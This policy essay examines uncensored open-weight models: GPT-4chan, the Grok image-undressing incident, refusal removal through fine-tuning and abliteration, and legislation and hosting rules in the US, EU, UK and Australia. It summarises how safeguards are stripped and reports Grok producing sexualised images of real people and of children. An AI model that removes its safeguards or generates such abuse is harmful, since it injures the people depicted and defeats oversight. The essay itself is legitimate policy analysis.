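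Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, presents an estimate of 23,000 images of children as a minimum by writing "at least". The estimate corresponds to about 101 images in the sample, so chance alone gives a range from about 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes in judging ages would widen that range. Even 19,000 images would be a grave failure by a company that controlled every copy of its model.

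Some images were bigoted as well as sexual. The publication Indicator reports that Grok accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) also describes illegal Nazi and Islamic State material among the more than 20,000 images it analysed.

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, but Grok's separate app reportedly still undressed people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that a month later Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

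A court can make such an order against xAI because the company runs the model, but nobody could carry out the order for an open-weight model. Closed models therefore have an advantage, but only if the company acts. xAI took about two weeks to restrict the feature on X, and the restrictions still left gaps.

### Applying the framework to racist text

Someone who wants a racist pamphlet can write it, copy it from a website or, judging by ADL's results, get some of it from an unmodified model. The main defences are moderators, automatic filters and, in some countries, criminal law. These act on the published text in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. An uncensored model saves this person a little effort, and the marginal risk is low.

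The usual reply is that a model can produce far more text than people can. Kilcher's bots made over 30,000 posts in about three days. A person writing one post a minute would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. At $15 an hour, the work would cost $7,500, while a home computer drawing 500 watts for three days uses a few dollars' worth of electricity.

This comparison is too favourable to the reply, because a spammer without AI would paste old posts, which is faster still, rather than write 30,000 new ones. A language model adds new text that fits the conversation, so filters that look for duplicates won't catch it and readers are less likely to recognise it as spam. Fine-tuning on a racist forum makes the model produce such text more reliably.

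Writing the text is also only part of a spammer's work. Kilcher pointed out that most sites require a login, which a modified model does not provide.

Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware is more private than using a closed model, whose developer can monitor requests, but no more private than writing by hand. This privacy therefore adds little for a lone author and more for someone who needs thousands of posts and would otherwise have to use a closed service.

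Tse and colleagues note that a closed service can mark its output as AI-generated, while anyone running an open-weight model can remove the mark. They argue that this makes large manipulation campaigns cheaper and extends their reach. This is a serious concern if a campaign pretends to be a crowd of ordinary people. It matters less for an openly racist post, which a moderator can delete without knowing how it was written.

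Nobody knows how much hateful text online comes from modified models. Casper and colleagues note that the scattered use of open-weight models makes their effects hard to trace and their harms and benefits hard to weigh. The marginal risk from automated posting could be substantial, but Kilcher's experiment is the only well-documented case, and it took place on a board already full of hateful posts.

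### Applying it to sexualised images of real people

Kapoor and colleagues themselves applied the six steps to fake sexual images. This abuse is older than open-weight image models. People used Photoshop, then face-swapping programs, and by 2020 users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Social media platforms can remove known images, and a non-profit helps them coordinate, but abusers can also share images through anonymous or encrypted channels.

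Open-weight models still made this abuse much easier. People could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and once someone had shared the result, others could use it with far less skill than Photoshop requires. The paper cites several real incidents. It describes stopping the spread of image models as generally infeasible, because many run on a phone or laptop, but calls a crackdown on models tailored to this abuse "feasible and warranted".

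The answers differ mainly because images take more skill to make. Almost anyone can write an insult, but few people can make a convincing nude picture of a classmate. A modified image model therefore gives its user a new ability, while a modified text model mostly saves time. Privacy and cost also matter more for images, because someone who once had to find and perhaps pay a skilled stranger can now make the picture alone.

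The defences differ too. Deleting a racist post after an hour limits how many people see it, but a sexual image can harm the victim in a private chat among 20 people who know them, where no moderator will see it.

The Grok incident complicates this analysis. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that closed developers can enforce safeguards against such images, though they also warned against assuming that closed models are always safer. In early January 2026, an X user could sexualise a photograph by sending Grok a short request. A likeness add-on offered little extra to someone who wanted that kind of image, but it was still useful to someone who wanted pornography, since many of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing rather than nude.

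When X restricted the feature, the advantage of the add-ons grew again, although nobody had changed them. The marginal risk of an open-weight model therefore depends partly on what companies with closed models allow at the time. This also illustrates the boiling-frog objection, since a new likeness model seems to add little risk compared with Grok in early January, but both add a great deal compared with Photoshop.

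### What modification is good for

A complete comparison also has to include benefits. Most of those that Tse and colleagues list, such as independent audits, private use of sensitive data and support for neglected languages, require open weights and sometimes ordinary fine-tuning, but not the removal of refusals. The case for uncensored models is therefore narrower than the case for open weights.

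Research on abuse is part of that case. Kapoor and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who used models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, because most closed models would have suppressed the output they needed. A moderation team might want thousands of invented hateful posts to test a filter, or a model that will translate an abusive message without refusing. Security testers also benefit. These uses are a good reason to make such models but a weaker reason to publish them, since researchers could instead share them with approved applicants, as Oakden-Rayner proposed for GPT-4chan.

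Removing state censorship is a stronger argument for public release. Ko's abliterated Qwen model, for example, no longer refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, though it still leaned toward Beijing's position on Taiwan. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open models is that people other than the developer can decide what behaviour is acceptable. The maker of Heretic says he wants something similar, and the argument is most persuasive when a government has influenced the developer's choices.

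The benefits of uncensored models should also be compared with what people can get from other models. Someone curious about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown can ask an American or European model if they have access to one. An uncensored Chinese model is most valuable to people whose government blocks foreign services, or who depend on software built on Qwen. Running the model on their own computer also keeps their questions private. The same privacy protects people making racist propaganda, and no change to the weights can provide it to one group without the other.

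Nobody has measured these benefits well, and Kapoor and colleagues say that even the economic benefits of open models are largely undocumented. But the benefits clearly differ between text and image models. Researchers, novelists and people living under censorship would lose something useful if every uncensored text model were removed, whereas almost nobody has a legitimate use for an add-on made to undress one particular woman.

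## Proposals to regulate the release of open weights

A law could in principle prevent models like GPT-4chan by barring developers from publishing the weights that people like Kilcher fine-tune. Legislators in Sacramento, Brussels and Washington have worked for several years on rules for releasing AI models, but nearly always to address much larger models and much deadlier harms.

### The case for restricting release

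Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues more carefully that the risks of open release might outweigh the benefits for some very capable future models, and that developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access.

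The main reason for caution is that release is permanent, since nobody can switch off a model for people who have already downloaded it. A developer can still withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in a case described in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide.

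Permanence matters only if the model might do serious harm. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B, that there is a probability p that it also causes a harm H, and that the developer could find out by keeping it closed for a year, at a cost b in lost benefits. Releasing now is worth B − pH on average. Waiting, and then releasing the model only if it proves harmless, is worth (1 − p)B − b. Waiting is therefore better when

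p(H − B) > b

If B is 10, H is 100 and b is 2, waiting is better than releasing immediately once p is above about 2 per cent. If H is smaller than B, waiting is never better, however likely the harm. The argument for waiting is therefore strong for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and weak for one whose worst known use is writing insults. The calculation assumes that a year of closed use would reveal the danger, which is doubtful unless the developer fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals and tests what it then does.

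Supporters of restriction add that safeguards can be removed after release. In TamperBench, all 21 models either became much more harmful under attack or were already harmful and stayed so. A developer that publishes weights is therefore in effect publishing every version that others can cheaply make from them. Opponents reply that closed models also fail, as when Grok edited photographs to undress people. This shows that closed models aren't necessarily safe, but xAI could restrict Grok once it decided to, while a developer can't restrict weights that others have already downloaded.

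Nobody monitors how people use an open-weight model, so its developer will learn of a campaign of abusive posts only if someone else discovers it. Hosts can partly fill this gap because they see what people upload, but they don't see what people generate on their own computers.

### The case against restricting release

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and are safer because more people can examine them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open weights, which the Trump administration had been considering. Masnick reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic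 did not sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick thinks it wants to forbid everything that makes such models good. All of these companies have a stake in the outcome. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

Researchers also object that without access to weights, nobody outside a few companies could have found the internal direction that controls refusals, or shown how quickly fine-tuning removes them. Supporters of restriction answer that developers could give approved researchers access, and that small, older models are good enough for many experiments. Such access would work better for well-connected universities than for independent critics, whom companies might turn down.

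Open weights also make AI cheaper. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and competition among these companies pushes the price toward the cost of computing. A ban on open weights would protect sellers of closed models from much of this competition, which is a reason to scrutinize any ban they propose.

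In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher and teacher, warned that if governments allow only approved organisations to have powerful models, those organisations may end up dominating everyone else. The June directive to Anthropic is evidence for his side as well as the other, because one government cut off customers around the world with a single letter. Critics usually reply that open weights give power to attackers too. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so releasing them gives less power to ordinary people than Howard's argument suggests.

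The availability of foreign models is probably the hardest objection for a national legislator to answer. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese laboratories the "global default" for open-weight AI, and 10a Labs found that about half of new uncensored uploads use models of Chinese origin. If American companies stopped publishing weights, modifiers could switch to Chinese models such as Qwen. Supporters of restriction can reply that the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and that keeping the most capable American models closed gives defenders those months to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws. This is a fair point about cyberattacks, but a delay would not prevent racist text, because a model good enough to write it has been public since EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021.

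### NTIA's report and SB 1047

The US government considered these arguments in 2024 and decided to wait. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, NTIA assessed marginal risk, much as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It advised the government to collect evidence on risks, compare it with thresholds for concern, and remain able to act if a threshold was crossed.

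President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA by encouraging open-weight models.

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparably grave.

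The derivatives covered by the bill included versions fine-tuned by other people. Anyone who spent at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have become responsible for the new version. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible. Meta, for example, would have had to consider what other people might fine-tune a sufficiently large Llama model to do. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but amendments limited this to copies they controlled because they could not shut down anyone else's.

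Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that the bill would make developers defensive and hurt open-source work. Wiener's side could answer that the bill required only reasonable care against extreme harms, not perfect foresight. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

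Newsom's objection applies fairly well to GPT-4chan, apart from the degree of danger, and no version of SB 1047 would have covered a model that small. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mostly on transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states that have enacted laws on the most advanced models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

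### Open models under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the first two requirements. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret this exemption narrowly, excluding developers that charge for the model or forbid its commercial use.

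The exemption also does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are public. The Act's preamble lists the spread of illegal or discriminatory content among systemic risks, so the text of European law comes closer to covering hateful output than the American bills do. However, the code of practice that many large developers have signed concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

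A person who modifies someone else's general-purpose model can also become a provider, with duties limited to the modification. According to the guidelines, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

A standard approximation shows how high that threshold is. Training a language model takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating the corrections takes about four more. Take a model with 8 billion weights whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes it on 3 million:

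Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³

Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷

The hobbyist's training run uses less than a millionth of the computation needed to meet the threshold, and would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. LoRA uses even less computation because the program does not calculate corrections for the frozen weights, and abliteration involves no training.

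Kilcher used far more data than most hobbyists and would still have fallen well short of the threshold. GPT-J's makers trained it on about 402 billion tokens, so the one-third threshold would be 134 billion. If the 134.5 million posts in Kilcher's dataset averaged 40 tokens each, which is a guess, he trained on about 5.4 billion tokens, or about 4% of the threshold. GPT-J also probably wouldn't count as a general-purpose model, because training it took about 1.4 × 10²² operations and the guidelines use 10²³ as the rough minimum.

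The Commission set the compute threshold deliberately, to decide who should write the documentation for what is nearly a new model, and it expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first. But the amount of computing a modification uses is a very poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples.

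The Commission can revise the one-third figure without amending the Act, because it appears only in guidelines. The Digital Omnibus, the set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly about postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The bigger change in 2026 was in enforcement. Interviewed by Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains that the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers and fine them since 2 August. About three weeks later the Commission sent its first requests, reportedly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among others. Uuk describes a debate about AI agents that escape control and hack other organisations, and about who should pay for the damage, with little mention of modified models that produce offensive output.

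### The United States in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the bills now under discussion. The executive branch has acted on its own, starting with an order that President Trump signed in early June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the order establishes voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most advanced ones. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that the government can get access up to 30 days before release. For open weights, only a review before release can prevent harm, but a voluntary scheme won't reach a Chinese developer or a hobbyist who doesn't want to take part.

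Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September three senators were negotiating a separate bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a release, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

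Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer. He also cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who explains that Anthropic fears the government's power over Anthropic more than the government's lack of power over everyone else. That fear is understandable after what happened in June. But a court case takes time, and a judgment after publication is almost useless for open weights. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

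Two stronger proposals followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

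*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR and SAFE bills with a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has put forward without Obernolte. MONITOR would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and would set no binding safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

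A licence or test required before release suits open weights better than an emergency order, because release cannot be undone. Testing only the developer's own version would reveal little about the modified versions that will exist a week later, so evaluators would have to remove the model's refusals before testing what it can do. Timing is another weakness of SAFE. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers may have published several more generations of weights.

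### Fine-tuned versions in the bill texts

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report on a model's capabilities, restrictions and risks when releasing its weights, if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. In that case, the bill treats "releasing a model weight" as a substantial modification. It does not ban open release or require a license for it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the report is due "before or when" the developer deploys the model. Whether the report comes before or at deployment hardly matters for a closed model, but a developer releasing open weights could publish the report and the weights at the same time, leaving nobody time to object before the release.

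The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. A developer that ignored the order could face fines of up to $10 million a day. Once the weights had been openly released, such an order could do little more than make the developer take down its own download page.

The bill is less clear about how it would treat someone who fine-tunes a large open-weight model. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification the developer applies". If a company publishes a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a hobbyist adds 10¹⁷ more, the total is still above the threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model. Whether the hobbyist is a "frontier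 developer" depends on whether the company's computing counts as the hobbyist's.

The more natural reading is that the hobbyist is not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must have trained a model "using" that much computing power. If a court disagreed, the hobbyist would have to give the government a transparency report and notify it of serious incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The heavier duties, which start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI, would still not apply. California's current law already has the same ambiguity, because its wording is almost the same in the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

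A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst who formerly advised the Trump White House, treats whoever fine-tunes a model or substantially changes its weights as the developer of the new version. This avoids SB 1047's problem of holding a company like Meta responsible for what strangers do to its models. But the rule would be much harder to enforce, because most people who make uncensored models use pseudonyms and have no company to fine.

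Under the FRONTIER text, developers must protect only "nonpublic" weights from theft and tampering, so the requirement doesn't cover open models. The text also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a marginal-risk test whose baseline excludes other AI models, so a developer could not defend a dangerous release by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers.

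### Export controls and a safe harbour

Export controls are hard to apply to open weights because publishing a file online makes it available in every country. American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote controls on model weights that applied only to closed models, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right points. The obvious point is before publication, while one company has the only copy. After publication, export rules can only restrict things that people can't download, such as the chips needed to run the largest models.

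The Manhattan Institute would use the law to encourage companies to release more open weights. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits when they cooperate on security, including against Chinese theft of their models. The institute proposes granting this protection to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. It hopes that developers who now start with Qwen or DeepSeek would switch to American models, which the institute considers safer, partly because tests found the Chinese models much easier to jailbreak.

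That advantage would mostly disappear once someone modified the American models, since fine-tuning removes refusals from both American and Chinese models. The proposal would probably give people who modify models better ones to work with. Its independent evaluators could still catch a model with dangerous knowledge of weapons, provided they tested a version without refusals.

### Whether the triggers cover a racist model

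The American proposals use similar definitions of the harm they are meant to prevent. The figures for Anthropic's draft come from The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

| Proposal | Models covered | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Over 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
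| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Senate talks | The most advanced models | Catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats |

GPT-4chan would be too small for any of them to cover. Training its base model, GPT-J, took about 1/7,000 of the computing set by the 10²⁶ threshold, and training the 8-billion-parameter model in the example above took about 1/140. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

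Even if someone fine-tuned a real frontier model on /pol/, the July text would also require the harm to come from a single incident in which the model gave help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, escaped control, or acted without human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft. Kilcher's bots acted with little oversight, but they posted insults, which the text does not list.

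In 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. If a racist chatbot had persuaded him to do it, the bill would very likely not apply. The number of deaths would have been high enough, but a human committed the murders, with guns and without any secret technical help. The bill would also not cover Grok's sexualised images of women, although a major developer ran that model.

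SAFE leaves somewhat more room for other harms, because the government would write the safety standards and could in theory include them. But its sponsors talk about public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and its liability rule covers a model's unintended actions, which would not include abuse by a bot that someone deliberately trained to abuse strangers.

These gaps are deliberate. The legislators who wrote the bills want to prevent catastrophes, and a narrow definition keeps the government from using emergency powers against speech it dislikes. It also means that the bills are not a remedy for racist or sexist models.

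### Whether offensive content justifies limits on release

Lowering the size threshold and adding hateful output to the list of harms would be a poor way to close the gap, as experiments on fine-tuning show. Every open-weight chat model that researchers have seriously attacked has lost most of its refusals, and a base model has no refusals to remove. A rule against releasing any model that others can train to write racist text would therefore forbid the release of practically every capable language model, including small ones that people use for translation or medical notes. A weaker rule requiring developers to train their models to refuse would stop only people who use the models unmodified.

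Banning the release of open weights would bring little benefit. Thousands of uncensored models are already online, as are the older base models, and an American ban would not bind Chinese developers. One more model therefore adds little risk of hateful text, except perhaps in automated campaigns. In the United States, constitutional protection for offensive speech would be another obstacle to a ban.

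Some advocates of restriction could reasonably cite the research on offensive content to show how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, since refusals of requests about weapons have the same weakness. But the case for restriction also requires separate evidence that the model contains dangerous knowledge. Developers can partly prevent models from acquiring such knowledge by filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology.

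Many small increases in abuse could add up to serious harm even though no single release would be harmful enough to block. This boiling-frog problem is a better argument for including offensive content. NTIA's 2024 advice to keep collecting evidence was a sensible response, but it depends on someone measuring how much online abuse comes from modified models, and nobody has done so.

The case for regulation is stronger for sexual images of real people, because these have identifiable victims. Limits on releasing large models would not prevent such images, since the early versions of Stable Diffusion are small and have been public since 2022. Requiring developers to clean their training data before releasing a model would be more useful. David Thiel of Stanford reported in 2023 that LAION-5B, the public dataset used to train those early versions, contained over a thousand images of child sexual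 abuse, and developers lose nothing legitimate by removing them. Cleaning the data would not stop someone from later using a LoRA to add a particular woman's face.

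## Rules aimed at hosts, modifiers and illegal content

Governments that do not restrict the release of weights can still regulate the sites that share modified models, the people who make those models, or the text and images that people produce with them. Rules of all three kinds now exist for sexual images of real people and of children. Far fewer rules cover racist and sexist text, partly because most of it is legal in the United States.

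### Hugging Face's content policy

When Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan in 2022, it had no settled rules for such models. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company presented a revised policy with consent as a core value and promised to intervene in disputes between users and model makers "only when necessary". According to extracts in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the policy restricts sexual content created without explicit consent and content that promotes discrimination or hate speech. It also prohibits models designed to break into computer systems or write malicious code.

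The policy does not explicitly ban uncensored models, so moderators have to decide what each one is for. The code-sharing site GitHub has the same problem. Its *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects designed for making child sexual abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and explains that moderators look at how a project is configured and marketed. A test based on marketing is easy to apply, but a modifier can pass it by rewriting the description without changing the weights.

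In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its maker had advertised as abliterated for offensive cyber operations. A month later, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 under a milder name. Other accounts openly advertised models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

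Some of them could arguably stay up for security testers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished that from offering such models to everyone. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn" about them. That disagreement may explain a cautious policy, but it doesn't explain why two similar models from one account got different treatment.

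Hugging Face has been just as inconsistent about sexual deepfakes, which its policy clearly forbids. Reporters for Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent the company a list of offending models in July 2025. It removed some of them but did not ban the most active uploaders. A year later, AI Forensics tested the site's image editors and found that only 3 per cent of the tools it audited had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, then referred the matter to the European Commission, a French police reporting service and the country's media regulator (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

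Australia has made more progress by regulating model hosts directly. Its online safety rules cover "model distribution platforms". According to guidance from the regulator, eSafety (2026), these platforms may have to enforce rules against child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, respond to user reports, and deter people from storing such material. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms in 2025 to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps against those two kinds of misuse. If Hugging Face does not enforce the new terms, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The change does not cover racist text or sexual images of adults.

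On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer. Nvidia could afford many more moderators than Hugging Face, and a scandal would hurt it more. But it also has a commercial interest in open models, so it is hard to predict whether enforcement will become stricter.

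More moderators would be useful because automatic screening works badly on a site as large as Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models. Suppose 5,000 of 3 million models break a rule, and a program flags 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4,500 models that break a rule and 29,950 that don't, so 87 per cent of the flagged models would be legitimate. Someone would have to check all 34,450, or the site would delete a lot of legitimate work.

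### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, the largest known source of models of real people, banned them in May 2025, mainly because of pressure from card payment processors. That spring it had already banned several kinds of extreme sexual content under the same pressure. It had also stopped people earning money from content that showed real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor still dropped it, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site announced it would stop taking cards on 23 May.

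Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated the day before, announced the ban on models and images of real people. The company called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. The American law probably did not force the decision, because it covers images, not models, and platforms had another year to comply with it. A similar site, Tensor.Art, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

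Payment companies therefore achieved in a few weeks what years of criticism had not. They can do the same to any site that depends on card payments, without waiting for a legislature or a court. But users have no say in the companies' rules and nowhere to appeal. Civitai's ban covers every depiction of a real person, however innocent, including fan art of a film character that looks like the actor. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire. Payment companies also have little influence over volunteers who share files for free.

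### What removal achieves

Civitai users started saving the models before the ban took effect. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. If both figures are about right, roughly nine in ten of the deleted models did not reappear on Hugging Face, though some may be on other sites or private disks.

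The copies were also harder to find because the uploaders gave them generic names. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not bring them up, so a user had to know about a separate website that matched the deleted models to their copies. As with other takedowns, the extra difficulty probably deters casual users more than determined ones. A woman depicted in one of these models benefits even if a few hundred people still have the file.

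The archive also made the copies easy for Hugging Face to find. Civitai had recorded a hash for each model, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, which different files almost never share. 404 Media traced copies using a list of the deleted models' hashes from the researchers Wagner and Cetinic. Hugging Face could check every upload against such a list with practically no false alarms. However, the method catches only exact copies, because any change to a file, such as compressing it, produces a new hash.

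Hosts can also reduce a model's use without deleting it. The Dolphin series of uncensored text models powers 30 per cent of the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, mainly because Ollama's model library includes it by default and a programmer can install it with one command. Of the applications' description files, 43 per cent mention Ollama and only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If Ollama dropped Dolphin from its library, copies would remain available elsewhere, but fewer programmers would choose it without considering alternatives. Dropping it would also make many harmless applications slightly harder to build.

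### The British offence for image generators

Britain has gone furthest in making a modified model itself illegal. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, created an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The term covers anything made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse, which can include a LoRA add-on as well as a complete model. Parliament has since passed the bill as the Crime and Policing Act 2026, though new British offences often take effect only when ministers later set a date.

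The words "made or adapted" protect people who own an ordinary image model that someone else could misuse. The offence also covers possession, so police can charge a suspect for having the tool even if they find no illegal images on the suspect's computer. A law like this makes it risky for researchers to test whether a model can produce such material, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting approved developers and charities run these tests.

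Extending a possession offence to uncensored text models would be a mistake because it would criminalise thousands of people who have one for lawful reasons.

### The EU ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material. The ban was added by an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July and gave companies until December to adapt, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

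Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions for breaking the ban. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make the prohibited images. A provider of a general image tool can also break it if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", a user can get them without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. An unmoderated image editor that undresses people on request seems to meet the second test. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

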